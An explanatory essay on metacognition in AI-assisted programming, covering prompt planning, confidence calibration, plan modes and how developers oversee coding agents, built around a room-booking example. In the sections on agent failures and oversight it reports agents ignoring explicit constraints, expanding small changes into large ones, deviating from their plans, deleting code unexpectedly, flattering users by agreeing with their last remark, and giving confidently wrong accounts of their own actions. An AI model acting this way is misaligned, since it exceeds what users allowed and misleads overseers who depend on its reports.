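# Metacognitive demands on developers who program with AI, and the tool designs that support them

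## What is metacognition, and where does it enter programming with AI?

Metacognition is the monitoring and steering of one's own thinking. A programmer who reads a function and notices that its purpose is still unclear is monitoring, and rereading the function in response is steering. People do this in any demanding task, but generative coding tools have made it a larger share of programming. Developers who use these tools write fewer lines themselves and spend more of their effort deciding what to ask for, following what the tool does and judging the results.

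### The object level and the meta level

The developmental psychologist John Flavell coined the word "metacognition" in the 1970s, modeling it on "metalanguage", while studying what children know about their own minds. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science quotes his definition, "knowledge and cognition of cognitive phenomena", which covers attention and problem-solving as well as memory. The definition does not explain how a mind could monitor and direct itself.

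*Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) proposes a mechanism for metacognition that divides thinking into two levels. The object level does the task, such as recalling a word or writing a loop, and the meta level keeps a running model of the object level's progress. Information flows from the object level to the meta level through monitoring, and back through control, which can start an activity, continue it or end it. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. Speaking brings back no information, so control without monitoring leaves the meta level with no information about how the task is going.

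Control also follows the model whether or not the model is accurate. In an experiment that Nelson had run with a colleague, college students preparing for a recall test were told to study each item until they were sure they would get it right. They recalled 49% of the items. Their control worked as it should, since they stopped when they felt sure, but their monitoring was inaccurate. Each student had only one try at each item, so the figure is not a general estimate of how badly people monitor themselves. Still, a developer who ends a code review because they feel they have understood the code is making the same kind of decision on the same kind of evidence.

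Metacognitive feelings arise throughout a task. Examples in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science include familiarity and curiosity beforehand, confusion and a sense of error during the work, and a feeling of being right at the end. One cue behind these feelings is fluency, or how easily a person takes in information. Fluency often goes with correct answers, but in hurried reasoning it can make a wrong answer feel right.

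### One function, written by hand and with a tool

Education researchers commonly split metacognitive work on a problem into planning, monitoring and evaluation. To see what each involves, suppose an office's booking system needs a function that merges overlapping room bookings, so that 9:00–10:30 and 10:00–11:00 become one occupied block from 9:00 to 11:00.

A developer who writes the function by hand starts by planning. An obvious approach is to sort the bookings by start time and walk through the list, but the developer also needs to decide how to handle bookings that touch without overlapping, such as 9:00–10:00 and 10:00–11:00. A developer who misses that question while planning will face it while writing the code, because comparing one booking's end with the next one's start requires choosing between "less than" and "less than or equal to". Pausing over that choice is monitoring. The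 developer may also pause at the line that extends a block. Copying the newer booking's end time is quick, but a developer who pictures a 10:00–11:00 meeting inside a 9:00–12:00 one will see that this would cut the block off at 11:00. Finally, the developer evaluates the code by running some cases, considering whether they would have exposed a mistake, and deciding whether to stop.

Now the developer types "merge overlapping bookings" into a tool and has a complete function within seconds. Those three words may be all the planning the developer does. The function either merges touching bookings or keeps them separate, and the developer may never learn that there was a choice. Monitoring is harder without the best cue, which is hesitation over a half-written line. Any doubt has to come from reading finished code that looks fluent, so more depends on evaluation. A test with three staggered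 bookings will pass even if the function mishandles a meeting inside another meeting. That would be a silent defect, an error in generated code that passes the checks the developer can see. A good tool will usually handle the meeting inside a meeting correctly because the problem is a textbook one, but coding skill can't tell it whether this particular office wants touching bookings merged.

Developers can still plan before they prompt, but AI tools can often produce a working solution from a minimal request. *Scaffolding Metacognition in Programming Education* (2025) describes the risk that students will therefore hand over the planning, monitoring and evaluation together with the code. In *Plan More, Debug Less*, Phung, Choi and Wu (2025) built an AI hint system around the same phases and gave it to 102 students in an introductory data science course. Students who asked for planning hints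 tended to earn higher grades, regardless of question difficulty or student ability. This is a correlation, and careful students may both ask for planning hints and earn higher grades. On harder tasks, students asked for more debugging hints but not more planning hints. This second result is more informative because it suggests that difficulty alone does not prompt people to plan.

### What each kind of tool leaves to the developer

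An inline completion is code that a tool suggests at the cursor while the developer types. GitHub Copilot, which also includes a chat assistant and coding agents, offers inline completions that GitHub compares to autocomplete. In some editors, Copilot also predicts the location of the next edit. The developer still plans and structures the program, but has to make many small decisions about whether to accept a suggestion, change it or keep typing.

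A chat assistant answers questions and writes code in conversation. The developer has to describe the task, decide what the assistant needs to know about the project, fit the answer into the existing code and test it. The developer is still involved in each step, so GitHub groups chat with inline suggestions as "assistive" features, which people use while they work on the task themselves.

A coding agent is a model that plans, edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats until it judges the task done. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for one such agent, describes a loop of gathering context, acting and verifying. Given a single instruction to fix some failing tests, the agent might run them, read the errors, find and read the relevant files, edit the code and run the tests again. Anthropic advises users to delegate as they would to a capable colleague and to let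 the agent choose which files to read and commands to run. Users can interrupt the agent at any point, and a setting controls how often it interrupts them. In manual mode, it asks before editing files or running shell commands. In automatic mode, the default for terminal sessions in current versions, a classifier reviews most actions and blocks risky ones without asking the user.

Anthropic's *Loop engineering* explains that when the agent stops, the developer checks the result and writes the next prompt. The agent has already done some checking by then, but it can only compare the code with the tests, the project and the wording of the request. If a request to merge bookings doesn't say what to do when one booking ends just as the next begins, the agent can't find out by testing the code and would have to ask the developer.

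In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) studied what developers still have to do when they delegate work to agents. They watched 19 experienced developers use agents on their own projects and had each one draw a diagram of how they supervised the work. They started with an older model of how people supervise autopilots and industrial robots, and had to change it in several places. The older model separated making a plan from translating it into commands, but for these developers the written plan was the command. Some developers did other things while the agent ran instead of watching it, so Park and colleagues added waiting as a stage separate from monitoring. They also made reviewing finished work its own stage, which one developer described as looking for "the gap between my intent and the result".

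Developers also write about review more than about planning or monitoring. In 30 Reddit threads that Park and colleagues coded closely, 366 of 1,114 excerpts concerned review, 204 planning and 73 monitoring. The researchers had selected these threads because they were rich in discussion of supervision, and the number of excerpts about an activity is weak evidence of how many hours developers spend on it.

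### Prompting, judging and deciding what to automate

Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI*, offer a general, three-part framework to explain why generative AI tools rely on users' metacognition. They compare the user to a manager who delegates to a team. A manager must first decide whether to delegate at all, and then must know the goal, break it into tasks that others can carry out, and judge the work that comes back.

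To write a prompt, users need to be aware of their own goals and able to break a task into parts. Someone who does a job by hand can leave many intentions unspoken, as the developer could with the touching bookings until the comparison required a decision, but someone writing a prompt has to state them. When the result disappoints, the user has to work out why. Perhaps the prompt was vague, the model is weak at this sort of task, or the same prompt would work on a second try, since the output varies from run to run. Each explanation calls for a different next move, so the user needs a fair idea of how good the prompt was and the flexibility to change approach.

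Developers who judge AI output need confidence that matches their actual ability to judge it. Tankelevitch and colleagues base this on experiments with older AI systems that gave advice but didn't generate content. In a chess study, players' confidence in themselves predicted how much they relied on the AI, but their confidence in the AI did not. Generated code is harder to judge because there is more of it to check and it can contain errors that no human would make. It also arrives fast, and people rate an answer as more correct when it appears sooner after the question. With an inline completion, the developer doesn't have to write a prompt but still has to judge the output. Judging may even be harder in this case, because the developer has to work out what the suggestion is for.

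Deciding what to automate requires confidence, meaning a realistic sense of how well one would do the task with and without the tool, and flexibility, meaning a willingness to change habits when the tool gets in the way. One quoted programmer had turned off automatic suggestions and requested them only for repetitive code or out of curiosity.

This argument is theoretical. Tankelevitch and colleagues ran no experiment but reinterpreted earlier user studies using psychological research, and they acknowledge that nobody had yet measured and manipulated users' self-confidence with generative AI. Their evidence often has another possible explanation. In one study, people without expertise tried to improve a chatbot by rewriting its prompts, and some avoided effective designs even after the interviewer had demonstrated them. The original researchers attributed this to habits carried over from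 talking to humans. Tankelevitch and colleagues attribute it to low metacognitive flexibility, though they grant that the system gave people little feedback on their prompts. Findings on novice programmers also conflict. Some novices relied on Copilot before attempting anything themselves, while another study found no sign of overreliance. The framework is most useful as a guide to what researchers should measure, and some have since begun to ask developers how sure they are of particular pieces of generated code.

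Metacognitive demand is one part of cognitive load, which is the total mental effort a task takes. It is how much the task requires a person to monitor and steer their own thinking. Raising this demand raises the load, but load can also rise for other reasons. For example, Tankelevitch and colleagues point out that typing a prompt takes more effort than speaking it but requires hardly any more monitoring of one's own thinking. In programming, remembering the order of a library function's arguments takes effort at the object level, while deciding whether one remembers it well enough to skip the documentation takes effort at the meta level.

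The two can therefore move in opposite directions. If a tool supplies the arguments, the developer no longer has to remember them but has to decide whether they are right. In *AI Didn't Make Programming Easier. It Just Made It Differently Difficult*, Osborn argues that the hard part of programming is likewise moving from recall to judgement. Whether the total demand on the developer falls depends on the verification load, which is the work of checking and repairing generated code. Only measurement can determine whether it does.

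### Ten suggestions, two developers

"Well-adjusted" confidence can mean good calibration or good resolution. Calibration is how closely a person's average confidence matches how often they are right. Resolution is how well their confidence separates the cases they get right from those they get wrong. For generated code, confidence is how sure the developer is that a suggestion is correct. Suppose a tool makes ten suggestions, six of them correct, and two developers rate their confidence in each one.

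| | Confidence in the six correct suggestions | Confidence in the four wrong ones | Average confidence | Gap from the 60% that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Developer B | 90% | 70% | 82% | 22 points too high |

Developer A is calibrated but has no resolution, because the ratings don't distinguish the four wrong suggestions from the correct ones. Developer B is overconfident by 22 points, but the ratings separate correct suggestions from wrong ones perfectly. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, use a similar case to show that calibration and resolution are distinct. They also describe the Brier score, which combines the two by averaging the squared difference between each confidence rating and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Despite being overconfident, Developer B scores slightly better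 than Developer A, at about 0.20 compared with 0.24.

Someone can also appear calibrated on average while misjudging every suggestion. A person who gave 40% to the six correct suggestions and 90% to the four wrong ones would still average 60%, the same as the share of suggestions that were correct. Fleming and Lau's formal calibration score guards against this by comparing confidence with accuracy separately at each level of confidence. A single question at the end of a session can measure only the average gap. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging*, a review of research on older adults, notes that researchers can measure calibration with such an overall estimate or with item-by-item ratings, but resolution requires a rating for each item.

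The difference affects which suggestions each developer checks. Suppose both accept a suggestion without checking it whenever their confidence is at least 80%. Developer B accepts the six correct suggestions and checks the four wrong ones, which is ideal, while Developer A checks all ten. If the threshold drops to 65%, Developer B accepts all ten, including the wrong ones, because B's confidence ratings are inflated. No threshold works for Developer A, who would accept either all ten or none. Better calibration would help Developer B choose the right threshold, but Developer A first needs a way to tell correct suggestions from wrong ones.

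Appropriate reliance means accepting output that is good enough and rejecting or checking output that is not. Overreliance means accepting too much, and underreliance means accepting too little. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour that an observer can record case by case. A developer may distrust a tool and still merge its code to meet a deadline. Of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that the paper reviews, 20 used novices, so the results may not apply to professional developers.

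Reliance on AI-generated code is also hard to measure. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a common measure, the share of cases in which people abandon their first answer for the AI's. But a developer who asks a tool for a function usually hasn't written a first answer. Scores for appropriate reliance can also rise without any gain in judgement. In the experiment behind *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which did not involve code, an AI adviser was right in 75% of trials. Appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% with overall advice alone to 66.9% with more detailed advice and explanations, but participants were no better at telling good advice from bad. The score rose because they followed the AI more often and it was usually right; they would have scored 75% by following it every time.

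## What must a developer plan before the tool writes code?

Putting one's intentions into a prompt is a skill of its own. Tankelevitch and colleagues cite research on writing in which people found it far harder to give a language model explicit instructions than to give it a text to work on, because they had to switch from thinking about their argument to thinking about instructions. Novice programmers had similar trouble. Experienced programmers have an advantage because they are used to identifying specific goals and breaking a problem into parts. One developer wrote instructions "as precisely as I would for a stupid collaborator".

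### One request and the decisions it leaves open

Suppose the developer of the office booking system asks an agent to "let people cancel bookings". The agent can't write the feature without settling at least five questions that the request leaves open. The table gives one possible answer to each, with a test that would show whether the code follows it.

| Open question | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
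| Who may cancel? | The person who made the booking, or an office administrator | A colleague tries to cancel, gets an error, and the booking remains |
| Until when? | Until the meeting starts | At 9:01, an attempt to cancel a 9:00 meeting fails |
| What happens to the record? | The system keeps it and marks it as cancelled | After a cancellation, the room is free and the record still exists |
| What about weekly meetings? | Cancelling affects only the chosen date | Cancelling the meeting on 5 March leaves the one on 12 March in place |
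| Who finds out? | Everyone invited gets one email | Cancelling a meeting with three invitees sends three emails |

Another office might reasonably answer every question differently. The agent may infer some answers from the existing code, for instance if the system already keeps old records instead of deleting them. The code is less likely to show whether assistants should be able to cancel their managers' meetings, a question that is also missing from the table.

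Writing the tests also checks the developer's own thinking. A developer who can't say what should happen at 9:01 has found a decision they still need to make. The agent can safely make many other decisions, such as what to name a database column, so the developer also has to judge which open decisions matter.

*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a prompt in which an experienced developer did much of this planning. The prompt was for a feature that lets users score annotations from 1 to 4. The developer specified which keys set the score, where it appears on screen and when the program should save it, and told the agent to ignore one set of panels for now. The developer then listed three implementation steps, named some of the functions involved, and asked for only the first step.

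### How much detail is enough?

A language model will turn a one-line request, a list of requirements or step-by-step pseudocode into plausible code. A compiler rejects a program that uses something undefined, but the model gives no sign that a request was too vague or needlessly detailed. Advait Sarkar and colleagues named this problem "fuzzy abstraction matching". Tankelevitch and colleagues explain that it leaves users unable to tell what the system can do, so they can't choose the right level of detail for their requests.

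The developer has to decide how much detail to give the tool. With too little, the tool fills the gaps with guesses, but a developer who gives too much does most of the programming in English and may rule out a better design that the model would have found. The right amount depends on the stakes and the model. "Let people cancel bookings" may be enough for a demonstration that nobody will use. One developer whom Huang and colleagues surveyed in 2025 had needed to break tasks into small pieces a few months earlier, but found that newer models could handle larger ones.

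*What It Wants Me To Say* (2023) proposes a remedy for people who program as a means to some other end. After the tool generates code from a request, it translates the code back into a plain-language request that would reliably produce the same code. The user can then edit this new request. This is meant to teach the user how to phrase requests, which an explanation of the code wouldn't do. For the booking system, the tool might return "mark the booking as cancelled if the requester made it, and email each invitee". The developer would see how much detail to include, and might also notice that the request doesn't mention a deadline. If an agent edits twenty files, the restatement would be a long document.

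### Why a bad result is hard to diagnose

Suppose the prompt asked for an email to every invitee, but the new feature cancels meetings without sending any emails. The developer can reword the prompt to check whether the wording was the problem, ask for the emails alone to check whether the agent can handle them, or run the same prompt again to check whether the failure was due to chance.

Because output varies from run to run, a developer can't be sure from a single trial whether a prompt is clear. Suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of runs with a clear prompt and 30% with an unclear one, and the developer initially thinks the two are equally likely. After one failure, there is still a 30% chance that the prompt was clear. Yet Tankelevitch and colleagues describe users who drew firm conclusions about a chatbot from very little experience. They add that changing one part of a prompt can alter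 an unrelated part of the output, which makes two attempts harder to compare.

Asking the agent what went wrong may not help. Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) observed in *Sharp Tools* that an agent tended to agree with whatever the developer had said last. One participant lost confidence in the agent because it would undo a change as soon as they called the change wrong.

Diagnosing what went wrong is hard even for outsiders who can read the conversation. For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 20,574 coding-agent sessions from 1,639 software projects. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer objected to the agent's actions or corrected it, and kept the 16,118 that a second pass confirmed. The model could not determine a cause in 27% of these episodes, or in about half of those that involved faulty code. Two researchers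 who labelled a sample of 100 by hand agreed on the cause only 65% of the time.

The remaining episodes give a rough idea of how much developers could gain from better planning. In 27% of all episodes, the agent had misread what the developer wanted, and in 44% of those the request had left out something important. One agent took "pagination" to mean a page that keeps loading as the user scrolls, when the developer wanted separate pages to click through. A fuller request might have prevented that. But underspecified instructions contributed to only 15% of all episodes, whereas agents' failure to follow clear instructions contributed to 36%. One agent, for example, expanded a minimal database change into a full migration. A developer who writes down every requirement therefore still has to check that the agent followed them, and the tests in the booking table would help with that too.

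These shares cover only problems that developers noticed and objected to in the chat. They leave out cases where someone quietly fixed the code or never realized that the agent had misread the request. The model's labels for causes matched the researchers' agreed labels in only 72% of the sample. The 16,118 episodes also don't mean that agents usually fail. In *SWE-chat* (2026), the source of more than a quarter of the sessions, a language model rated most sessions as largely successful. Tang and colleagues also found that the number of episodes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, although violations of explicit constraints made up a growing share of episodes.

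### Planning ahead and planning along the way

Developers rarely plan everything in advance, and sometimes they can't. In *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) watched 20 programmers use an early version of Copilot that completed code but had no agent. They identified two modes of working. In acceleration, the programmer knew what to write next and accepted or dismissed short suggestions almost without pausing. Programmers who could break the problem into parts often worked this way. In exploration, the programmer didn't know how to proceed, so they described a goal in a comment and looked through the suggestions for an approach.

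Barke and colleagues illustrate exploration with a programmer who wants a histogram but has never used the plotting library. Copilot's code gives her a plan that she couldn't have written herself. The first three suggestions have a similar structure, so she concludes that Copilot has understood the task. Three suggestions from one model could easily share a mistake, so she gets better evidence when she then runs the code and looks at the histogram.

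Developers who use agents still often plan as they go. *SWE-chat* sorts sessions by user behavior. "Vague requesters" underspecify the task and leave decisions to the agent. The most common type is the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal throughout and corrects the output in detail. Nitpickers apparently know what they want, but they state some of it only after they see output that doesn't match.

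The professionals studied by Huang and colleagues did more of their planning before the code existed. The researchers observed 13 developers with at least three years' experience and surveyed 99 more. Of the 11 building new features, eight wrote their own plans, two revised a draft by the agent, and one wrote a plan and had the agent polish it. They also kept control later by reading changes, running tests or watching how the program behaved.

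Survey respondents mostly found agents good at following well-defined plans (28 mentions in favour, 2 against) and bad at vague or open-ended tasks (none in favour, 7 against). They disagreed about letting agents do high-level planning, such as designing a system's architecture (13 in favour, 23 against). As a compromise, some developers used the agent as a critic, and one of the developers observed had explicitly asked it to challenge a proposal.

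This is good evidence about the habits of experienced developers, but Huang and colleagues didn't measure whether careful planners produced better software. They also recruited survey respondents through AI-related projects on GitHub, and only 6% of the people they contacted replied.

### Splitting the task

Kumar and colleagues come closer to measuring how much planning helps. They watched 19 Microsoft developers use the agent built into the code editor Cursor to work on 33 open issues (bug reports, feature requests and similar tasks) in projects the developers already knew. Some gave the agent the whole issue at once, while others divided it into subtasks and moved on only when satisfied with the last result. Developers who split the work resolved 83% of their issues, compared with 38% for those who handed over the whole issue. They also put in more effort, writing 11.0 prompts per issue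 compared with 7.0, and read existing code more often.

The gap is large, but the developers chose their own approach, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting. One participant handed over self-contained issues whole and gave more guidance on those that touched many parts of the code. If others did the same, splitting would look less effective than it is. Knowledge of the project could bias the result the other way. Developers succeeded on 14 of the 22 issues where they told the agent things it couldn't have learned from the issue or the test output, and on 2 of the 7 where they didn't. Those who split the work supplied such knowledge more often. The sample is also small, most participants were new to Cursor, and the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken. The gap could be much smaller with a current agent.

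Participants included that knowledge in 49% of prompts that asked for new code and 65% of prompts that asked for corrections. People seem to remember what the agent needs to know when they see it make a mistake. Splitting the task into small steps might help because they would see mistakes sooner.

Professionals often keep the steps small even when the plan is long. Two of the developers Huang and colleagues observed had plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent do more than six at a time. The median across participants was 1.8 steps per prompt. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers working on enterprise software usually delegated only small tasks that an agent could finish within about a minute. Anthropic advises developers to delegate as they would to a capable colleague, which leans toward handing over more at once. This is guidance from a company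 that makes agents, not a measured result, though it applies to much newer agents than the one Kumar and colleagues tested.

### Plan modes and editable plans

In plan mode, a coding agent drafts a plan that the developer can revise before the agent starts on the code. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) describes how the agent reads the relevant files, traces how the parts depend on one another and then sets out what it will change and how. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all offer such a mode. A developer who reads the plan for the cancellation feature might notice that it would delete records and correct this in one sentence.

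Plans also affect how well the agent performs. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of 16,991 agent runs in which suitable plans helped agents resolve more issues, but agents with poor plans did worse than agents with no plan. The agents often departed from the plans they were given.

Much therefore depends on the developer's review, which is often shallow. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners, and six of them described skimming plans, limiting their review time or approving plans with little scrutiny. Five had accepted plans that they didn't fully understand. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line, which is a defensible way to divide the effort. Another barely reviewed the finished code because "I already saw it in the markdown [plan] before". That is riskier because agents often depart from their plans. In one deployed system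 that Felder and colleagues cite, engineers approved 82% of the plans, but this could reflect either good plans or inattentive review.

The plans may also leave out what the developer most needs to see. Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, searched 36,710 GitHub projects for plans saved in the tools' own folders. They found 85 plans in ten projects, 66 of them in a single project. The plans averaged 876 words and mostly covered implementation steps, the files involved and how to test the result. None was mainly meant to clarify requirements. A developer could read such a plan for the cancellation feature and learn which files will change without learning who may cancel. Developers had revised only seven plans after saving them, although they may have made changes before that. The search missed plans that developers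 kept elsewhere or never published.

Felder and colleagues built Waypoint, a code editor extension, to direct developers' attention to the important parts of an agent's plan. Its plans list the agent's assumptions and mark whether each rests on evidence in the code, an outside source, a check not yet done or nothing. The plans also show the main decisions with the alternatives the agent rejected, and collapse details that only the agent needs. The developer can comment on a passage, reject an assumption, edit the text or add a test, then send the plan back for revision.

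In a trial, 16 participants planned one feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. With Waypoint, more of their interventions concerned how the software should behave and how to verify it, and fewer concerned the plan's presentation. They felt more in control and more ready to accept the agent's proposed work, but spent longer reviewing. The shift in their interventions is the most encouraging result, because a vague request leaves behavior and verification open. Readiness to accept a plan is a benefit only if the plan is sound, and Felder and colleagues cite research in which plausible plans led people to trust an agent too much. A single session also can't show whether developers would keep spending the extra time in their daily work.

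### Clarifying questions and written specifications

An agent that asked "Who may cancel?" would save the developer from having to think of the question. Waypoint instructs its agent to ask about choices that it can't settle from the code, but this works only if the agent notices the gap. Felder and colleagues cite research in which language models asked fewer clarifying questions than people do and often left ambiguities unresolved. In the misread requests that Tang and colleagues traced to missing detail, the agents likewise chose a plausible interpretation and carried on.

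Questions also interrupt people. Some developers in those sessions had told agents to stop asking for confirmation, and one practitioner interviewed for Waypoint had learned to answer repeated requests with "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Waypoint therefore treats an assumption as accepted unless the developer rejects it. This saves effort, but any assumption the developer overlooks goes straight into the code.

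Developers may be more likely to answer specific questions than general ones. The agent that Kumar and colleagues studied suggested a next step in 62% of its responses, and participants replied to only 7% of these suggestions. The suggestions they answered were more specific. This evidence is indirect because the agent was mostly offering to do more work, not asking about requirements.

Specification-first tools demand the most planning. Spec Kit and Kiro divide it into a specification, a technical plan and a task list, and the developer reviews each document before the tool generates the next. These reviews are meant to help the developer catch a wrong assumption, such as one about who may cancel, in the specification, before technical detail makes it harder to notice. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) reports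 about 42,200 matches on GitHub in October 2025 for files in Kiro's folder and 1,600 for a file that Spec Kit creates. These counts indicate that developers have tried the tools, but they don't show whether the developers' software improved.

The main drawback is that developers now have three documents to review, when many already skim one. The practitioners Felder and colleagues interviewed often sent small changes straight to the agent because planning could slow them down, and planned more for large features, unfamiliar systems and sensitive components.

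## What must a developer keep track of while the tool works?

Once a tool starts producing code, the developer has to monitor both the tool's work and their own understanding of it. An inline completion requires a small decision and then disappears. An agent adding the cancellation feature may work for minutes without asking anything, while the developer can follow its steps or do something else. A developer who runs three agents also has to remember what each of them was doing.

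### Inline completions and the checks that people put off

*Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) measured how programmers spent their time when completions were the main kind of AI coding tool. Twenty-one people at a large company did a short coding task with that year's version of Copilot. Each then watched a recording of their session and labelled every stretch with one of 12 activities, such as writing new code, waiting for a suggestion or checking one. Copilot showed them about four suggestions a minute, and they accepted roughly a third.

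Checking suggestions took 22.4% of the average session, more than any other activity. Writing new code took 14%. Participants spent 51.5% of their time dealing with Copilot, which included checking suggestions, waiting for them, editing them, writing prompts and putting off checks. Nobody did the tasks without Copilot, so we can't tell from these figures whether checking replaced slower work, such as typing or searching the documentation. More than half of the participants had also never used Copilot before. The percentages are now mainly of historical interest, but the model of activities is still useful because it shows how one activity leads to another. For example, after writing new code, participants most often went on to check a suggestion (59% of the time).

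Programmers sometimes accepted a suggestion without fully checking it, intending to come back to it. They did this to see the code with syntax colouring, or because Copilot was offering a function line by line and a single line made little sense alone. They checked the code immediately afterwards in only 53% of these cases. In the rest, they had to remember that some of the code was still unchecked, although it looked like all the other code. Programmers later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted without fully checking, compared with 18% of those they had checked first.

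In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a similar labelling method with 76 people, mostly students. Of these, 62 could use any AI tools they liked and 14 worked without AI. Running code made up a larger share of labelled intervals for the AI users than for the other group (by about 10 percentage points), as did evaluating suggestions (by 7 points), while reading and comprehension made up a smaller share (by 15 points). AI users apparently kept track of the code more by running it and less by reading it. However, the 14 people without AI had rarely or never programmed with it before, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

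### When should a suggestion appear?

Developers accept suggestions more often at some moments than at others. Mozannar and colleagues' participants accepted 58% of the suggestions that appeared after they had been waiting for one, 31% after they had been writing new code, and 17% after they had been editing their own code. They accepted only 11% while they were in the middle of writing a prompt, so Mozannar and colleagues propose that the tool wait until the prompt is finished and then offer several suggestions at once.

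The proposal is sensible, but the researchers didn't test it. The tool would have to recognize what the programmer was doing, and they had too little data to train a model to do this accurately. A low acceptance rate also doesn't measure distraction, since a programmer can dismiss a suggestion by continuing to type.

An on-demand mode avoids guessing, because the tool stays silent until the developer asks for help. Fraser, Deng and Thai (2025), in *How customization supports developer engagement*, recommend adjusting such settings to the task. They tracked student developers' eyes and found that the AI chat received nearly 19% of their visual attention during mechanical work, but less than 1% when they had to interpret a cryptic function. The students often ignored even accurate suggestions that would have saved them time. However, the experiment didn't compare settings, and the students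 seem to have shut out the AI without needing one. On-demand help also requires metacognition, because developers have to notice that they need it, and someone who has misunderstood a function without realizing it won't ask.

### Following an agent's work

With an agent, the developer has fewer interruptions but much more to catch up on. In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) had 20 students work on the same type of task with Copilot and with OpenHands, an open-source agent. All of them used Copilot regularly, and none had used an agent before. They solved 60% of the tasks correctly with the agent and 25% with Copilot. Participants who succeeded averaged 12.5 minutes of their own time with the agent and 25.1 minutes with Copilot.

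That saving leaves out the time the agent was running, even if the participant was watching it. Chen and colleagues counted only the time between agent runs, when the participant was reading the results and writing a new request. Including the running time raises the total to 27.9 minutes, slightly more than with Copilot. Developers therefore save time only if they can do something else while the agent runs, and one participant complained of "just kind of sitting there".

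Of the 20 participants, 55% said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, although the overall preference fell just short of statistical significance. With Copilot, they had to run the code and deal with errors themselves, and one said that the bad code and the errors helped in understanding the changes. Some discovered only afterwards what the agent had done. One participant asked it whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file, and another had not expected it to create ten files of more than 1,000 lines each.

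Experienced developers don't necessarily watch the tool more closely. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 regular users of agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, in the summer of 2025. These developers oversaw agents in four ways: they set limits and standing instructions in advance, planned with the agent, watched it run, and reviewed the results. They rarely watched, though. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning unprompted, and the others mainly glanced at it. The researchers suspect this was because the developers' tasks were small. If so, waiting for the result is reasonable, but it becomes riskier as tasks get longer.

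Watching the agent also had limited value for them. One developer estimated that the agent's explanations of its own actions were wrong 10% of the time, and the wrong ones sounded just as confident. Another had found that correcting an agent mid-task didn't work, and that it was better to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Developers relied on rough cues, such as an unusually long run or a conversation with too many turns, instead of following each step. These cues can show that an agent is stuck, but not that it is quickly building the wrong thing, such as a cancellation feature that deletes the records.

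The developers also took shortcuts in their reviews. Some treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, though the two often differ. Some took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the agent's summary for anything odd. When they didn't know a technology, they tended to trust the agent. One developer, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, shipped a feature in it after reviewing every line and judging that "they looked legit". This last shortcut is the most worrying, since developers use it where they are least able to notice a mistake. Interviews can't establish how common these habits are, and one company's developers dominate the sample.

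Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, observed how attention changed during a single task. They gave four software engineers, with less than one to more than ten years of experience, an agent called Cline and a ready-made prompt for a script that would find an Excel workbook with a "dashboard" sheet and copy some of its data to a new workbook. The engineers were attentive during planning, and three read the plan and conversation carefully. While the agent worked, two looked away from the laptop. At the end, they mostly checked whether the Excel file looked right, and only the engineer who found a problem investigated further. In a survey afterwards, which they answered without access to the code, none could say how many functions the script contained, and only two could reliably summarize the first one.

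Four engineers are enough to show that this happens, but too few to show how often. Even if half of all engineers could have given the number of functions, four chosen at random would all fail one time in 16. Nobody wrote the script by hand for comparison. The number of functions also matters little if the script works, and checking the output first is a sensible way to save effort when a script is small and its result is easy to inspect. The same habit would be more dangerous with the booking system, where a test cancellation could free the room and still delete a record that the office needs.

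### Approving each step or standing ready to interrupt

When an agent asks for permission before each command, its requests determine when the developer has to pay attention. If the developer lets it run without asking, they have to decide for themselves when to check on it and when to step in.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how users of Claude Code made this choice when manual approval was still the default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but do so by stepping in when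 something goes wrong rather than approving each action.

The data fit that explanation, but they also fit others. Users who approve every action can refuse one when the agent asks, so they have less need to interrupt. People who reach 750 sessions may have been different from the start, and may give the agent harder tasks. Users can also interrupt without paying close attention. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), but in 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a user could notice from how long it was taking. Claude itself classified these reasons, and Anthropic couldn't check the underlying conversations by hand because of its privacy rules.

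The median turn lasted only about 45 seconds, which left little to monitor. But the longest turns were growing. By January 2026, one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, whereas about three months earlier that cutoff was 25 minutes. The agent also helped decide when to stop. On the most complex tasks, it paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Whether it paused at the right moments is unknown.

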